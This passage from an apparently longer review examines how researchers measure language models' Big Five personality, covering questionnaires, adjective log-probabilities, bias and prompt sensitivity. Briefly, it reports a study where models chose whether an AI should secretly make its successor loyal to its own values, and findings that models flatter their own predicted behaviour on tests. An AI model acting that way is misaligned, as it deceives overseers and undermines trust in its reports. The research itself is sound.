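| D | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −1.9 | 2.0 |

Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness rise together, and neuroticism falls by the same amount. Any one of these four scores determines the other three, so the models differ on only two dimensions, even though each model can distinguish all five traits in people.

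In 2023, Sühr and colleagues asked whether a model is more like one individual or a whole population, and noted that researchers have treated models as both. Without personas, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most statements every time, even at a temperature of 1, which left too little variation for a factor analysis. Adding personas supplied the variation, but only between invented people simulated by one model.

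They also explain that a human test works on models only if it has measurement invariance, which means that the same level of a trait leads to the same pattern of answers in people and models. If an agreeable person and an equally agreeable model would answer the statements differently, their scores are not comparable. Researchers test for invariance by fitting the same factor model to both groups, but Sühr and colleagues could not complete this test because the factor model did not fit any of the language models.

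Differences between individuals are part of what psychologists mean by a trait. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists them among six defining characteristics. Its review of earlier studies found that most models had similar, socially desirable profiles. The same team then tested this on a large scale in *Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026). They first compared five Big Five questionnaires and found that the original items did not suit language models, but adapted versions could. They gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

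Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in the scores. The five-factor structure did not appear, because four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, much as in the four invented models above. A plausible cause is that assistant training shifts several traits in a favourable direction at once. Zierahn and colleagues found such a shift when they compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions.

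This is the best available evidence on differences between models, and it is a serious problem for comparing models on five separate traits. If the same held for adjectives, four of the five bars in a model's profile would show the same general tendency.

The single dimension found with questionnaires may not hold to the same extent for adjective log-probabilities. Two models that choose the highest answer for every agreeable statement get the same questionnaire score, however different their underlying probabilities are. Adjective log-probabilities have no such ceiling, so they could reveal differences that a five-point scale hides, but they could also show the same single dimension more clearly. Neither study settles this, because the story study uses adjective log-probabilities but doesn't compare models' own profiles, and the questionnaire study compares models but doesn't use adjectives.

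Differences between models can account for a small share of variance and still be consistent enough to identify each model. Shao and colleagues found that a model's answers to their seven questionnaires, together with the pattern of items it left unanswered, formed a reproducible signature, which weakened when they switched between English and Chinese. Such differences may not follow the Big Five. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) derived five factors from 25 models' answers to items written for language models, but the factors were responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

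The missing study would measure the 100 adjectives as self-descriptions in many models, using the same paraphrases and reference prompt for each. Its data table would have one row per model, containing that model's average corrected score for each adjective. If the Big Five held across models, the scores for "kind" and "warm" would correlate with each other across models and be largely independent of the scores for "organized" and "thorough".

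Such a study needs many models because a centred table with n rows has at most n − 1 components. With six models, five components would explain all the variance even if the adjectives were chosen at random. Closely related models add less information than unrelated ones, since ten versions of Llama, for example, share much of their training. The 244 models in the questionnaire study came from 49 families. Researchers analysing adjectives should check that their components still appear when they include only one model from each family.

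## What the mean profile says about a model

The scores below are invented. The first column shows an instruction-tuned model's scores from the four paraphrases about "my personality", run inside the chat template. The second column shows its scores when the same sentences are about the average person.

| Trait | Assistant | Average person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
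| Agreeableness | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Neuroticism | −2.0 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Openness | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

An agreeableness score of 2.4 corresponds to a ratio of about 11 in favour of the high-pole words, relative to the reference prompt. The model describes the average person as almost equally agreeable, and the assistant differs mainly in its high conscientiousness and low neuroticism.

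Scores on different traits aren't directly comparable because each trait has its own adjectives. A model that scores 2.8 for conscientiousness and 2.4 for agreeableness isn't necessarily more conscientious than agreeable, since harsher low-pole words for agreeableness could have produced a different score. It is safer to compare the same trait between speakers, or between models that received the same prompts.

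### No human scale, and more than one speaker

Questionnaire scores at least look comparable with human scores. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness over 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory, about 1.6 standard deviations above the human mean of 3.55 (SD 0.73). It was about 1.1 standard deviations below the human mean in neuroticism and almost exactly average in extraversion.

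Adjective scores can't be converted this way because there is no human average to compare them with. Even the questionnaire comparison is valid only if the items work the same way in models and people, which Sühr and colleagues could not establish.

A profile also describes the speaker that the prompts select, and the chat template has a large effect on which speaker that is. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) used about 90,000 continuations to trace how small open models describe themselves at successive stages of training. Without their chat templates, the instruction-tuned models largely went back to describing themselves as the pretrained models did. The template had a larger effect than any of the deliberate rewordings.

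Even when a model is asked to write in the first person, "I" may not refer to the model. When Šekrst asked an instruction-tuned model for its own diary, it described a typical human day. When asked to write as a fictional AI, the same model produced AI-like content in 12 of 25 entries. The models in this study had at most 1.4 billion parameters. A current commercial assistant has had far more training in its role and may keep to it more consistently.

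### The nearest direct evidence

No published study appears to have scored a model's own Big Five profile from the log-probabilities of trait adjectives, so there are no real means or spreads to compare with the invented ones. The evidence on what such a profile might show comes instead from sampled self-descriptions, questionnaires and multiple-choice tests.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) come closest in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded the internal activity of instruction-tuned models in their default role and while playing a wide range of characters, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted the average activity for the characters from the average for the default role to get a direction that points towards the assistant. They then added this direction to the activity of two pretrained models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models continued the phrase "I would describe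 myself as".

They sampled 400 completions at each strength, and another model sorted the first three traits in each completion into broad categories. Pushing towards the assistant made both models use more agreeableness words, such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Gemma also used fewer extraversion and neuroticism words, and Llama used fewer openness words.

This suggests that part of an assistant's agreeable self-description comes from descriptions of helpful people in ordinary text, since the pretrained models had never been assistants. The results don't give a mean profile for either model because they are changes under an artificial push. The sorting of words by trait was also rough, since the examples for neuroticism include "stubborn", which fits low agreeableness better.

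### What alignment training changes

Alignment training covers instruction tuning and the stages that follow it. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, measured its effect with TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions. To build the test, they had GPT-4 expand 71 statements from two questionnaires for people into concrete situations. In one, somebody who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. The four options include starting a quiet, solitary hobby and inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class.

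TRAIT covers the Big Five and the Dark Triad, three antisocial traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Each question has two options for the high pole of a trait and two for the low pole. Lee and colleagues put the options in two different orders, read the probabilities of the four option letters in each and averaged the results.

On a 100-point scale, five aligned models averaged higher than four pretrained models on agreeableness (78.3 against 66.7) and conscientiousness (91.0 against 81.7), and lower on openness (56.3 against 67.8) and extraversion (32.8 against 46.9). The comparison is loose because the aligned group included GPT-4 and Claude, while the pretrained group consisted of small open models.

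A better comparison follows one model, Llama 2 7B, through instruction tuning and then preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the change in score at each stage.

| Trait | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | +2.7 |
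| Openness | −8.2 | −0.1 |

Nearly all the change came from instruction tuning. Šekrst found a similar effect in a different model family, where instruction tuning made the models speak as an AI by default. Both results come from small models trained with published recipes, so preference tuning could easily matter more in other models.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the training texts could explain the changes. They trained a classifier to label text as high or low in each trait and applied it to the instruction-tuning data. For seven of the eight traits, the balance of high and low text matched the direction of the change in score. But the size of the imbalance matched the size of the change poorly. The data leaned most heavily towards low openness, yet openness changed the least of the Big Five.

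TRAIT measures which course of action a model favours in somebody's situation, while an adjective profile measures how the model describes itself. A model can recommend the conventional option and still call itself imaginative, so the two results can differ. Alignment training lowered openness on TRAIT, but all three GPT models in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* rated themselves well above the human average for openness on a questionnaire. Adjective results would probably look more like the questionnaire's, since both are self-descriptions.

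### What pretraining data changes

*Alignment Pretraining* used TRAIT to study an earlier stage, with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

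The extra documents had a large effect on a separate test of choices between two actions, such as whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to its own values. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action in 45 per cent of cases. The rate was 9 per cent with the documents about well-behaved AI and 51 per cent with those about badly behaved AI.

The Big Five scores, based on each model's most probable answer letter, hardly differed, but on the Dark Triad, the documents about well-behaved AI lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores compared with ordinary text. The filtered model's Big Five scores stayed closer to chance, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system is supposed to answer.

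A model's choices in dangerous situations can change a lot while its Big Five profile stays almost flat. Part of the flatness may come from the scoring, which counts only the most probable letter. If an agreeable option is already the most probable, its probability can rise from 40 to 90 per cent without changing the score. Log-probabilities of adjectives would show a shift like that. Each question also began by telling the model that it was an AI, so the scores describe how these models portray an AI system, not the mixture of human writers they would draw on to complete a sentence without that context.

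### A trained character or flattering answers

The simplest explanation of a favourable profile is that the developer trained the assistant to have a favourable character. Training can change how a model describes itself. *Persona Cartography: Charting Language Model Personality* describes ten variants of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one trained to amplify and one to suppress each Big Five trait. All ten shifted both in the traits they expressed and in how they identified themselves. Variants like these would make a good test of the adjective method, because the one trained to be more neurotic should score higher on neuroticism if the method works.

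But a model may also choose flattering answers because it recognizes a personality test. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) exposed it in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* by giving models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches and changing only the number of questions in each batch.

When GPT-4 was given 20 questions at a time instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its other four scores rose by 0.73 to 0.96. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations. A stable character should not depend on how many questions are asked at once. Given five questions, GPT-4 identified them as part of a personality survey with over 90 per cent accuracy, and announcing the survey in the prompt had about the same effect as asking five questions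 at once.

Reversing all the statements cut the shift roughly in half, so a tendency to agree could explain at most part of it. Salecha and colleagues found the bias in all the models they tested, which are now old, and it was stronger in the larger and newer ones.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that models are still biased in their own favour. Models predicted how they or a generic agent would behave on several evaluations. Where a high rate was harmful, they predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for the generic agent. On a capability test, where a high score is good, they predicted a higher score for themselves. Their predictions about the generic agent matched their own actual behaviour at least as well as their predictions about themselves.

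Adjective prompts ask for one word at a time, so the model can't infer from a series of questions that it is taking a survey. But the phrase "my personality" still reveals the topic. A researcher could add a few sentences that omit the word "personality", such as "As an assistant, I am", and see whether the profile becomes less flattering. A sentence about a typical AI assistant would also be a closer comparison than the one about the average person.

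### Bias towards one end of the scale

A questionnaire score can also reflect how a respondent uses the answer scale. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and compared them with 20,993 people. Some neuroticism items are forward ("I worry about things") and others are reversed ("I keep my cool"). A neurotic respondent agrees with the forward items and disagrees with the reversed ones, while a respondent who favours high numbers agrees with both.

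Let F be the mean answer to the forward items and R the mean answer to the reversed ones, on a scale whose midpoint is 3. The two tendencies are then:

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

A hypothetical model with F = 4.2 and R = 3.8 has a trait estimate of 3.2, close to neutral, and a bias of +1.0. Its neuroticism score would be 4.2 on a questionnaire with only forward items, but 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 on one with only reversed items, which would make it look calm.

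Among people, the correlation between F and R for neuroticism was −0.82. Among models it was +0.68, because models that agreed with "I worry about things" also tended to agree with "I keep my cool". If ρ is this correlation, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, which is 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across the five traits, this share ranged from 9 to 16 per cent for people and from 81 to 90 per cent for models.

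This is strong evidence against comparing models on questionnaires with few reversed items. It does less to explain why so many profiles look favourable, because some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. Either lean also cancels out of the mean on a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward and reversed items.

After Meyer and colleagues separated out the bias, most models were near the midpoint on every trait. They asked each question in a fresh conversation. GPT-4 was also fairly close to the midpoint when Salecha's team asked it one question at a time. A strongly favourable questionnaire profile may therefore appear mainly when the model can recognise the prompt as a personality test.

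Meyer and colleagues also read probabilities instead of written answers, and questionnaires still appeared more reliable the fewer reversed items they had. If adjectives work better, it will be because they have no answer scale.

More capable models have less of this bias. Across questionnaires and risk tasks, it averaged 0.23 in ten proprietary models and 0.48 in the open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the median text-generating model leaned towards agreeing by a modest 0.21 human standard deviations. But GPT-5.4-mini chose the extreme answers only 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people, so its scores will tend to look moderate whatever it is describing.

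Some differences between models are not biases of this kind. *Machine individuality* (2026) had models rate words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or how moral they are. Between 4.8 and 34.0 per cent of the variance came from individual models' distinctive reactions to particular words, after allowing for what all models shared and for each model's general lean. The models were rating words, not describing themselves, but the results suggest that there are differences between models for word-based methods to measure.

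### Separating praise from the trait

An adjective prompt has no statement to agree with, so a habit of agreeing can't affect the score directly. The nearest equivalent is a prompt that makes trait words of every kind more likely, but this effect cancels out of the trait score. A reference prompt works on the same principle as a remedy that *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes for models that favour "yes" or "no", which is to measure that preference with an input that has no content.

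None of this removes a model's preference for complimentary words, because that preference moves the two poles apart. Meyer and colleagues likewise note that their calculation for questionnaires would count social desirability as part of the trait. On Goldberg's list, the problem is worst for agreeableness, where nearly every high-pole word is a compliment and nearly every low-pole word is a criticism.

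The way to separate praise from the trait is to find desirable and undesirable words for the same pole. For conscientiousness, a small set with invented corrected scores might look like this:

| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| High pole | organized, thorough: +2.1 | fussy, rigid: −0.7 |
| Low pole | spontaneous, flexible: +1.5 | careless, sloppy: −1.3 |

Within each row, the pole is constant, and the desirable words score 2.8 higher than the undesirable ones. This difference is the praise effect. Within each column, desirability is constant, and the high-pole words score only 0.6 higher than the low-pole words. An ordinary trait score would compare "organized" and "thorough" with "careless" and "sloppy" and give 3.4, the sum of the two effects. When describing itself, the model in this example has a strong bias toward desirable words and only a slight one toward conscientious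 words.

With real data, the two rows will rarely agree this closely, but the researcher can average them. A large disagreement would mean that the model avoids critical adjectives more at one pole than at the other.

Goldberg's 100 markers don't contain enough suitable words for this. "Unrestrained" may work as an undesirable word for extraversion and "reserved" as a desirable word for introversion, but agreeableness would need additions such as "gullible" at the high pole and "frank" at the low one. People should rate the words' desirability before anyone scores them on a model. The undesirable words should also have no more negative prefixes than the desirable ones, or the praise effect will include an effect of word form.

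A large praise effect does not prove that the self-description is false. Developers try to give assistants good qualities, and a thorough assistant should give a higher probability to "thorough" than to "sloppy". But if thoroughness were the main cause of the scores, "fussy" should also score higher than "spontaneous", and in the example it scores much lower.

Undesirable words often bring in a second trait, which weakens the comparison. "Rigid" suggests low openness as well as high conscientiousness, and "gullible" suggests a lack of intelligence. Using several words per cell would help, as would running the same words on the average person. If the praise effect is just as large there, the model describes everybody favorably. If the trait effect nearly disappears for all five traits while the praise effect stays large, all five scores measure self-praise. That could also explain why four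 of the five traits merged in the questionnaire study by Zierahn and colleagues.

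## What the spread across prompts says

The table shows invented extraversion scores for four models, each measured with the same six prompts.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| B | 4.4 | 0.3 | 2.9 | −0.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.93 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
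| D | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | 2.19 |

Model A has a strong mean and a small spread. Any one of the six prompts would have given nearly the same result, so the researcher can conclude that the model's self-description is extraverted whichever of them is used. These scores don't show whether the model acts in an outgoing way.

Model B has the same mean, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The 95 per cent interval for its average, using the t-distribution, runs from about 0.0 to 4.0. With 24 prompts and the same standard deviation, the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 2.8, which would be strong evidence that the average is positive. Even then, if the scores follow a bell curve, about one new prompt in seven would make the model look introverted. A claim about model B should therefore be about its average over many prompts.

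Model C leans towards neither pole, relative to the reference prompt. It could be moderately extraverted, or the prompts may have raised the log-probabilities of "talkative" and "quiet" equally, which the separate pole averages would show. The measurement may also be insensitive, which the researcher can check by telling the model to play an outgoing character and seeing whether the score rises.

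Model D has the same mean as model C, but none of its prompts scores close to that mean. If the first three prompts are about chatting with friends and the others are about work, the model scores as outgoing in one setting and reserved in the other, and the researcher should report the two averages, 2.0 and −2.0. If the groups differ only in wording, no extraversion score is worth reporting until someone works out which words cause the split.

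The mean and standard deviation alone would not reveal the two groups. Scores of 3.1, 1.5, 0.4, −0.4, −1.5 and −3.1 have the same mean and standard deviation as model D's but do not form two groups. Five scores of −0.9 and one of 4.5 also come very close, but there one odd prompt causes the whole spread. A plot with one labelled dot per prompt makes these differences easy to see.

Real scores sometimes form separate groups. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, with many versions of their instructions. On one search task, a Qwen3 model's scores formed two groups. Its published result, which came from the standard prompt, fell in the smaller group with the higher scores, so it overstated the model's usual performance.

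### Changes of wording and changes of situation

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) uses a formula based on personality research that splits behaviour into three parts:

behaviour = stable level + response to the situation + noise

Paraphrases of a prompt keep the situation the same, so differences between their scores are noise and indicate a less reliable measurement. Changing the role or the situation adds a second kind of variation, which may be a real property of the model.

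Most of the variation in people's trait-related behaviour occurs within the same person from one moment to the next, according to the research that *Personas Are Not People* reviews. *PTCBENCH* (2026) lists life events, locations and situational cues among the causes. Someone who is talkative at a party and quiet in a library still has a personality, and a test that gave the same result in both places would miss the change in their behaviour.

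A researcher needs several wordings of each situation to separate the two kinds of spread. Suppose four paraphrases about the model in general give agreeableness scores of 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and four about the model after an insult give 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The standard deviation within each situation is only 0.08, so the measurement is precise, and the insult lowers the average score by 1.0. The standard deviation of all eight scores is 0.54 because it includes that drop, which makes the measurement look noisier than it is. If the paraphrases within each situation had a standard deviation of 1.0 instead, the same drop could easily be chance.

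Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, show that role and style can have systematic effects. They had GPT-5.2 play a chat partner, an electronics shop salesperson or an electronics shop customer in ten-turn conversations with another agent. The prompt could also specify a high level of one Big Five trait, an emotional or rational style, or both. They generated 20 dialogues for each of the 54 combinations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the traits GPT-5.2 expressed.

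The table shows the estimated share of each trait's variance that came from each factor. Combinations of factors and differences between repeated dialogues account for the rest.

| Trait | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |

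Role and style affected the model's apparent personality even when the prompt specified no trait. GPT-5.2 came across as more conscientious in the shop and more open in casual chat, which makes sense because only the shop conversation has a goal. An emotional style made it seem more agreeable but less conscientious and less emotionally stable.

This is good evidence that some of the spread across situations is systematic. But it is based on another model's impression of the dialogue, and GPT-5.2 might describe its own personality in the same words in all three roles. The 20 repeats used the same prompt, so they measure the randomness of generation. Without paraphrases of each role, some of the apparent effect of being a salesperson could come from how the prompt described the job.

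A factor's share of the variance also depends on how strongly the researchers vary it. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms and rated themselves on a 36-point scale. The assigned persona explained 92.3 per cent of the variance and the design of the prompt less than 1 per cent. Because average scores ran from 1.2 for the mildest persona to 29.0 for the most severe, almost any other factor would have explained a small share, even if it changed the scores noticeably. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), which tested how models respond to described situations, the persona explained less than 4 per cent of the variance and the scenario about 39 per cent. A standard deviation in the units of the score is easier to compare between studies than a percentage of the variance.

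### How much questionnaire answers vary

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this instability, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They tested 29 models, ranging from 1 billion to 671 billion parameters where the size is known, on the 44-statement Big Five Inventory and a 27-statement questionnaire on antisocial traits. They asked the questions one after another in the same conversation, in 250 random orders, and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. Most runs used a temperature of zero, so random sampling could not explain the differences.

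Changing only the order of the questions changed the answers. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Rewriting the statements to suit language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference.

The figure of 0.3 is the standard deviation of answers to single questions. Trait scores vary less because they average several answers. If nine answers varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.1. Real answers probably don't vary independently, so the standard deviation of a trait score is likely to be higher than 0.1.

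Question order should not affect the adjective scores, because each adjective prompt starts a new conversation in which the model can't see earlier questions or its replies to them. The results for paraphrases are more relevant. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the questions increased the variation beyond what reordering alone had caused. In the 19 smaller models it made no significant difference, perhaps because their answers already varied so much. Four models are too few to generalize about large models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a bigger model needs fewer paraphrases.

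Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the smaller models less consistent and the larger ones more consistent. *CAPE* (2025) also found that earlier answers can increase consistency, because the model treats them as examples to follow. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B relied heavily on these examples, while GPT models were less influenced by them. Consistency of this kind is a poor form of stability, because a conversation that started differently could produce a different but equally consistent personality.

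Reasoning before answering usually made the answers vary more, but it lowered perplexity in most of the models that Tosato and colleagues could test. Perplexity here is one divided by the probability of the chosen answer, so a lower value means the model was more certain of that answer. A model might reason its way to "2" in one run and "4" in the next, and give each a probability of 99 per cent by the time it answers. Adjective scores taken after reasoning could vary between runs in the same way.

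Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, which goes beyond their evidence from questionnaire answers. They also point out that large models may look stable because their average scores are more extreme. If a model already answers "5", a prompt that pushes it further towards agreement can't change the answer. Log-probabilities have no such ceiling, so the same model could have a small spread on a questionnaire and a large one on adjectives.

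### How far this carries over to likelihoods

Scoring answers by likelihood can exaggerate the effect of prompt wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions with right answers, using 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, they took the option with the highest likelihood as Gemma 2's answer, and its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

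Some of this gap would not occur with adjectives, because the templates also changed the format of the options, for instance from letters to numbers. But synonyms could also produce a gap. One paraphrase might lead a model to call itself "kind" and another to call itself "caring", which is not among Goldberg's 100 markers. The agreeableness score could then fall even though the two descriptions mean the same thing. If a judge rates the model's free self-descriptions alike under every paraphrase while the adjective scores vary, the word list is the likelier cause of the variation.

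In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), the trait that a statement belonged to explained 49 per cent of the variance in models' scores on the Big Five Inventory, so statements about the same trait got similar answers. This consistency disappeared when the scores came from the probabilities that models gave to written responses. Those responses were longer than single adjectives, so the result may not apply to words like "kind" and "warm". Still, it is another reason not to assume that a pattern in questionnaire answers also exists in likelihoods. The standard deviations that Suh and colleagues report for adjectives don't show how much likelihoods vary with the wording of a prompt, because they were calculated across stories.

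Temperature affects questionnaires and likelihoods differently. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters a 60-item questionnaire at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, with a prompt telling them to respond as if they were human. As the temperature rose, neuroticism scores fell (a correlation of −0.59) and extraversion scores rose (0.50), while the other three traits showed no significant trend.

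Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou compare this to research linking creativity with high extraversion and low neuroticism. A simpler explanation is that answers become more random at high temperatures, and random answers pull any score towards the middle of the scale. The researchers asked each question only once per temperature, so they could not measure how much answers vary at a given temperature. They found the answers fairly steady up to a temperature of about 0.5 and unstable above it.

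For adjectives, lowering the temperature scales up the scores. Halving it would raise model A's mean from 2.0 to 4.0 and its standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.28, without any change in the model. These figures are exact only if every adjective is a single token. Spreads from two studies should therefore be compared only if both studies used the same temperature.

### Stable scores can still be wrong

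Rajput, Song and colleagues (*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, 2026) tried to give models a personality by training them further on 1,652 essays by writers whose Big Five traits were known. Each writer counted as high or low on each trait, which gives 32 possible profiles. The researchers then asked the models to answer a questionnaire as a person with each profile, in three answer formats (numbers, phrases or letters).

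Training on the essays reduced the variance of the answers by roughly 15 to 33 per cent. With numbered answers, the variance for GPT-3.5 fell from 1.80 to 1.23. Rajput and colleagues calculated the variance over the 32 profiles, and a model that plays them well should give very different answers for an outgoing person and a shy one. The variance would be 4 if a model answered "1" for half the profiles and "5" for the rest, and zero if it ignored the profiles and always answered "3". The fall could therefore mean that the models told the profiles apart less well, though Rajput and colleagues take it as a sign that the questionnaire had become more reliable.

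The accuracy results don't help rule this out. No model matched all five traits for more than three of the 32 profiles, and guessing would match one on average. The test is strict, since a model that was right 70 per cent of the time on each trait independently would match only about five profiles. But in the main comparison, the only model to reach three was Gemma 7B before its extra training, and it matched two or fewer afterwards. The training made the answers less varied without making the profiles more accurate.

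A proposal from January 2026 aims for stability by relying less on what models write. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measure traits from a model's internal activity. They tell the model to show a trait strongly, to avoid it, or neither, and average its internal activity in each case. They then calculate how far the neutral case lies along the line from the low case to the high one. Another model rates the responses in the low and high cases from 0 to 100, and the trait score is:

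score = low rating + position × (high rating − low rating)

If the low responses get 10, the high ones get 90, and the neutral case lies 0.4 of the way from low to high, its score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

They repeated each method with ten sets of prompts. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B, as means and standard deviations on a 100-point scale, include these:

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
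| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 45.0 ± 18.1 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 38.5 ± 9.0 |
| Rated written answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 28.8 ± 2.9 |
| Internal activity | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |

Internal activity gave a smaller spread than the questionnaires or rated written answers for every trait and model. The comparison with rated written answers is fairer, because both methods used different questions in each prompt set, whereas the questionnaire sets reworded the same statements.

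The disagreement between the means is a bigger problem. For extraversion they range from 42.9 to 66.7, a gap nearly ten times the standard deviation of the internal method. At least some of these numbers must be wrong if they are meant to measure the same thing, and a small spread does not show which, since a method that always returned 50 would have no spread. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that their main claim is about reducing variance and that the absolute scores can reflect the rating model's preferences. The method could still be useful for tracking changes in one model, where a constant error matters less.

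### Memorised self-descriptions

A model can also give stable answers because it has learned a description of itself. Developers train assistants on many examples of assistants describing themselves. If those examples often use "helpful", "careful" and "curious", the model may produce the same words whenever a prompt resembles a question about its character. All the paraphrases would then get the same answer, and the scores would look like model A's. The small spread would show how well the model had learned the description, whether or not the description was accurate.

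In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that this can happen. They gave a Big Five questionnaire to six pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, using three system prompts and three temperatures, with three repeats of each combination. Scores from the tuned models varied 40 per cent less, although the reduction for agreeableness was not significant. That figure combines differences between prompts, temperatures and repeats, so the reduction for paraphrases alone could be larger or smaller. Despite this greater consistency, the tuned models' self-descriptions were poor predictors of their behaviour in tasks.

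Models may also have memorised the tests. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, removed the key word from questionnaire statements and asked 21 models to fill it in. GPT-5 supplied the right word 79 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 39 per cent. The models also scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at naming the trait or value that each statement measures. When told to aim for a particular score, the most advanced models typically came within 0.1 to 0.2 points of it.

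Not all of this is memorisation, since anyone who knows what extraversion means can tell that "is talkative" measures it without having seen the questionnaire. The study also didn't show that models use this knowledge when nobody asks them to aim for a score. Adjective prompts have an advantage because their sentences don't come from a published test, but Goldberg's list of adjectives is also public and sorted by trait. A model can also repeat a learned self-description without recognising that it is being tested.

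Scores for individual adjectives can help show whether the model has learned a stock phrase. If it has, one or two words such as "helpful" may produce most of the agreeableness score, while "warm", "generous" and "sympathetic" hardly differ from the reference. Removing "helpful" would then lower the score sharply. The researcher can also use prompts that are less like the usual questions about character, such as "Looking back at how I handled that request, I was", placed after an exchange. If the model calls itself "careful" even after an exchange full of careless mistakes, its spread will be small because its self-description does not depend on how it behaved.

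## Whether the profile predicts behaviour

A researcher with agreeableness scores for 30 models may want to know whether the high-scoring ones treat people more kindly. To find out, people who haven't seen the scores need to measure how kindly each model behaves. If the scores predict behaviour, they will correlate with these measurements across the 30 models.

No study appears to have tested whether adjective scores predict a model's behaviour. The closest evidence comes from questionnaires and from a study that scored whole replies by likelihood.

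### What a test of prediction needs

Many studies have too few models. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs roughly this many:

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Detecting a correlation of 0.4 between profile and behaviour takes about 47 models, and detecting one of 0.2 takes about 194. With 12 models, the true correlation would have to be about 0.73 to be detected. These figures assume that the models are unrelated.

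The measure of conduct also has to be reliable. If one set of raters judges a model considerate and another judges it rude, nothing can predict their ratings well. The highest correlation a study can expect to observe is:

√(reliability of the scores × reliability of the conduct ratings)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, even a perfect underlying relationship between them would appear as a correlation of 0.6. A low correlation is therefore informative only if the study also reports how closely the raters agreed.

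### Questionnaires compared with conduct

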